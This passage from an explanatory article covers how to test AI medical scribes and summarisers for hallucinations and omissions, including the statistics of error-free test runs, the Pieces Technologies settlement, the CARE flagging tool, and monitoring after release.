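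The point about testing is a weak defence, because tests are meant to predict what will happen in use, and Supply Ontario approved the tools despite the results. Review by doctors is a real safeguard, but the scribes didn't require doctors to confirm they had done it. Careful review would also take up some of the five hours.

A fairer objection is that the results are old. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) states that the findings apply to tools in use up to summer 2025, and describes a later national programme that tested vendors' tools with live demonstrations. That programme has covered more than 11.5 million patient encounters, so a serious error in one note per 1,000 would affect more than 11,500 notes.

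In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, two family doctors who use scribes argue that the most significant finding was the reliance on vendors' own statements, not the hallucinations. The accuracy results partly support this view, because the independent assessment of the notes found problems that the vendors had not declared.

### How many tests are enough?

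Two recordings were enough to reveal common errors, but they could never have shown that a scribe was safe. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would make a clean result happen only 5% of the time:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 tests, this is close to 3/n.

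| Tests with no errors | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

A scribe that produced perfect notes for both of Ontario's recordings could therefore still make errors in three-quarters of consultations. There were no hallucinations in SmartGuideline's 436 tests, but the true rate could still be up to about 0.7%.

Testers can allow some errors if they run more tests.

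| Errors found | Tests needed to show a rate below 1% | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

A team has to choose the number of tests and the number of errors it will allow before testing starts. If it plans 300 tests, finds an error and extends the test to 475, it has given itself a second chance to pass, so its true confidence is below 95%.

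Small tests also reject good software. If the limit is 0.1% and the software's true error rate is 0.05%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without an error. Software with a rate of 0.01% would pass 74% of the time. A developer whose product is only slightly better than the limit has good reason to pay for a larger test.

The calculation assumes that the test cases are independent. If testers generate 30 notes from each of ten consultations, the 300 notes are not independent, because they cover only ten conversations. Ontario's results have the same problem because all 20 vendors worked from the same two recordings. One drug name that was hard to hear could explain most of the 12 wrong drugs.

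The calculation also assumes that the judge notices every error. If clinicians miss half of the faulty notes, the true error rate could still be as high as 2% after 300 tests with no errors found.

### Pieces Technologies and one error in 100,000

Companies can advertise error rates far lower than anyone could easily demonstrate. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024) announced an agreement with Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software drafts clinical summaries. According to Healthcare Dive, the company had advertised a rate below 0.001% for "critical" hallucinations and below one in 100,000 for "severe" ones, which is the same rate. The attorney general called the company's figures "likely inaccurate". Pieces denied any wrongdoing, stood by its error rate and pointed out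 that the settlement wasn't financial.

Demonstrating such a rate would take a random sample of about 300,000 summaries with no severe hallucinations. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries, which is enough to draw that sample. But checking 300,000 summaries at five minutes each would take 25,000 hours.

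The rate also depends on what "severe" means. A company that counted only errors likely to kill a patient could report a tiny rate for software that often got drugs wrong. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* explains that the agreement requires Pieces either to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or to have an outside auditor substantiate them. A hospital buying software should ask for both a clear definition and an audit, because a clearly defined rate can still be wrong, and even an accurate one is of little use to a hospital that doesn't know which errors were counted.

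### Choosing cases from the harm scenarios

The example threshold was one omitted allergy per 1,000 mentioned. If patients mention an allergy in one consultation in ten, showing that a system meets this threshold would take about 30,000 ordinary consultations with no omitted allergies, or 3,000 if every consultation mentions an allergy. Testers can write or record these consultations specially. Software can then search the notes for the drug names, while people check the failures and a sample of the passes.

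Testers find faults even faster with difficult cases. Suppose the software omits 5% of allergies that patients mention in passing and 0.1% of those they state clearly. With 100 passing mentions, testers have a 99% chance of seeing at least one omission. If only one allergy in 20 comes up in passing, a random sample of 100 mentions would give them a 29% chance.

The 5% is not the rate in ordinary use, which is

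0.05 × 5% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 0.35%

An assessor who used 5% in the harm estimate would overstate the number of omitted allergies by a factor of 14. The conversion requires the share of difficult cases, which the hospital has to measure in its own consultations. At a clinic where one allergy in five was mentioned in passing, the same software would omit about 1.1% of allergies.

The hospital still needs a random sample of ordinary consultations to estimate the overall error rate and to find errors that no scenario covers. It could, for example, run the allergy check on 3,000 special cases and have clinicians read 300 random notes in full.

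### CARE: a limit on unflagged errors

A hospital can also set a limit on the errors that reach a reviewer without a warning. CARE, the software that Bedi and colleagues built to flag omissions, flags hallucinations too, and the hospital chooses the limit for each. For hallucinations, it works like this:

1. A powerful model, GPT-5, labels each sentence in a set of AI summaries as supported by the source or not. These are the calibration documents.
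2. A cheaper model, GPT-5-mini, judges each sentence five times, and CARE averages the results into a score from 0 to 1.
3. CARE flags every sentence with a score at or below a cut-off. It picks the lowest cut-off that keeps the share of documents with an unflagged hallucination within the limit.
4. In use, the cheaper model scores new summaries, and CARE applies the same cut-off.

The third step includes a small allowance for chance. With 350 calibration documents and a 15% limit, at most 51 may contain an unflagged hallucination, whereas a plain 15% would allow 52.

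For omissions, CARE uses one cut-off for how important a source sentence is and another for how likely the summary is to have left it out. The two have to be set together. When Bedi and colleagues calibrated only the importance cut-off and then added an uncalibrated cut-off for likelihood, the average share of omissions that went unflagged rose to between 19% and 50%, above the 15% limit.

CARE's omission limit holds with 95% confidence, and the minimum number of calibration documents is calculated the same way as for a test that finds no errors. A 15% limit needs at least 19 documents, because 0.85¹⁹ is just under 5%. A 1% limit would need at least 299.

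Both limits held on average in all five document collections that Bedi and colleagues tested. Between 5.7% and 12.8% of summaries had an unflagged hallucination, and CARE flagged 8% to 24% of summary sentences to achieve this. On average, it failed to flag between 2.0% and 10.4% of omissions.

These results hold only if new documents resemble the calibration documents, so a hospital can't calibrate CARE on radiology reports and use it on consultation notes. The limit applies to the average over all documents, so one group of patients could fare much worse. It also applies to errors as GPT-5 labels them. When two clinicians labelled 15 consultation notes instead, CARE failed to flag 6.7% of omissions by one clinician's labels and 21.0% by the other's, which is over the limit. It did better on hallucinations, flagging 88% of the sentences that clinicians marked across 46 documents.

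A more serious problem is that flagging an error doesn't correct it. In Bedi and colleagues' small study of reviewers, clinicians edited flagged and unflagged hallucinations at similar rates. A 15% limit on unflagged errors therefore doesn't limit how many errors stay in the record. Bedi and colleagues present the 15% limit as an illustration, not clinical advice, and it would be far too high for omitted allergies.

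### Removing a feature instead of testing it

*Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at three hospitals in Taiwan that uses a language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, to draft nurses' end-of-shift handover documents. During development, the model sometimes generated an average body temperature that wasn't in the patient's record.

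The team told the model to use only the supplied data and required nurses to check and confirm every document. Even with these safeguards, the team judged the residual risk "clinically unacceptable" for vital signs such as temperature and blood pressure. The hospitals stopped using the model for vital signs, and the system now displays the recorded values directly.

Chen and colleagues did not measure an error rate, so the decision to drop the feature rested on judgement rather than a test result. The decision was sensible, because the model only rearranged numbers that the system already held. Even a very low error rate is hard to justify when a hospital can get the same result without the risk. Writing summaries of radiology reports, by contrast, takes nurses' time, and the hospitals kept that feature.

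Nurses changed between 51% and 86% of the drafts, depending on the hospital, shift and month. The logs didn't distinguish corrections from changes of style, so the hospitals can't use them to tell how many errors the nurses caught.

### Testing after release

A clean result in 3,000 tests is evidence only about the version tested. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after a significant change to the model, its instructions or the rest of the system. It considers a smaller set enough for scheduled reviews, and suggests adding cases when users report problems that the tests don't cover. A hospital that relies entirely on clinicians to check its tests may not keep up with frequent updates, which is another reason to automate narrow checks such as the one for allergies. The hospital can also ask the vendor to keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

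Between updates, the hospital can sample live notes. Suppose clinicians check 100 random AI drafts a month, the normal rate of serious errors is 2%, and six or more errors trigger an investigation. Chance alone would cause a false alarm about once every five years. If an unannounced change raised the rate to 6%, the hospital would have a 56% chance of detecting it in the first month and about an 80% chance within two. A rise from 2% to 3% would take about a year to detect on average, so this sampling is useful only for catching large changes.

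Sampling is also a poor way to find rare errors. A hospital that checks 1,200 of its 10,000 notes a year leaves 88% of them unchecked, so it needs staff and patients to report incidents too. The number of reports can't replace a measured error rate, because omissions often go unnoticed and a fall in reports could mean either that the software has improved or that staff have stopped checking.

Each serious incident should lead the hospital to revise its risk assessment. Suppose a patient attempts suicide, and an investigator finds that the last doctor never asked about suicidal thoughts because the AI note had left out the patient's low mood. If the assessment has no scenario for this, the hospital should write one, set a threshold for it, add consultations that mention low mood to the test set, and search earlier notes for the same omission. If the omission is common, the hospital should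 stop using the software for such consultations until a new version passes the test.
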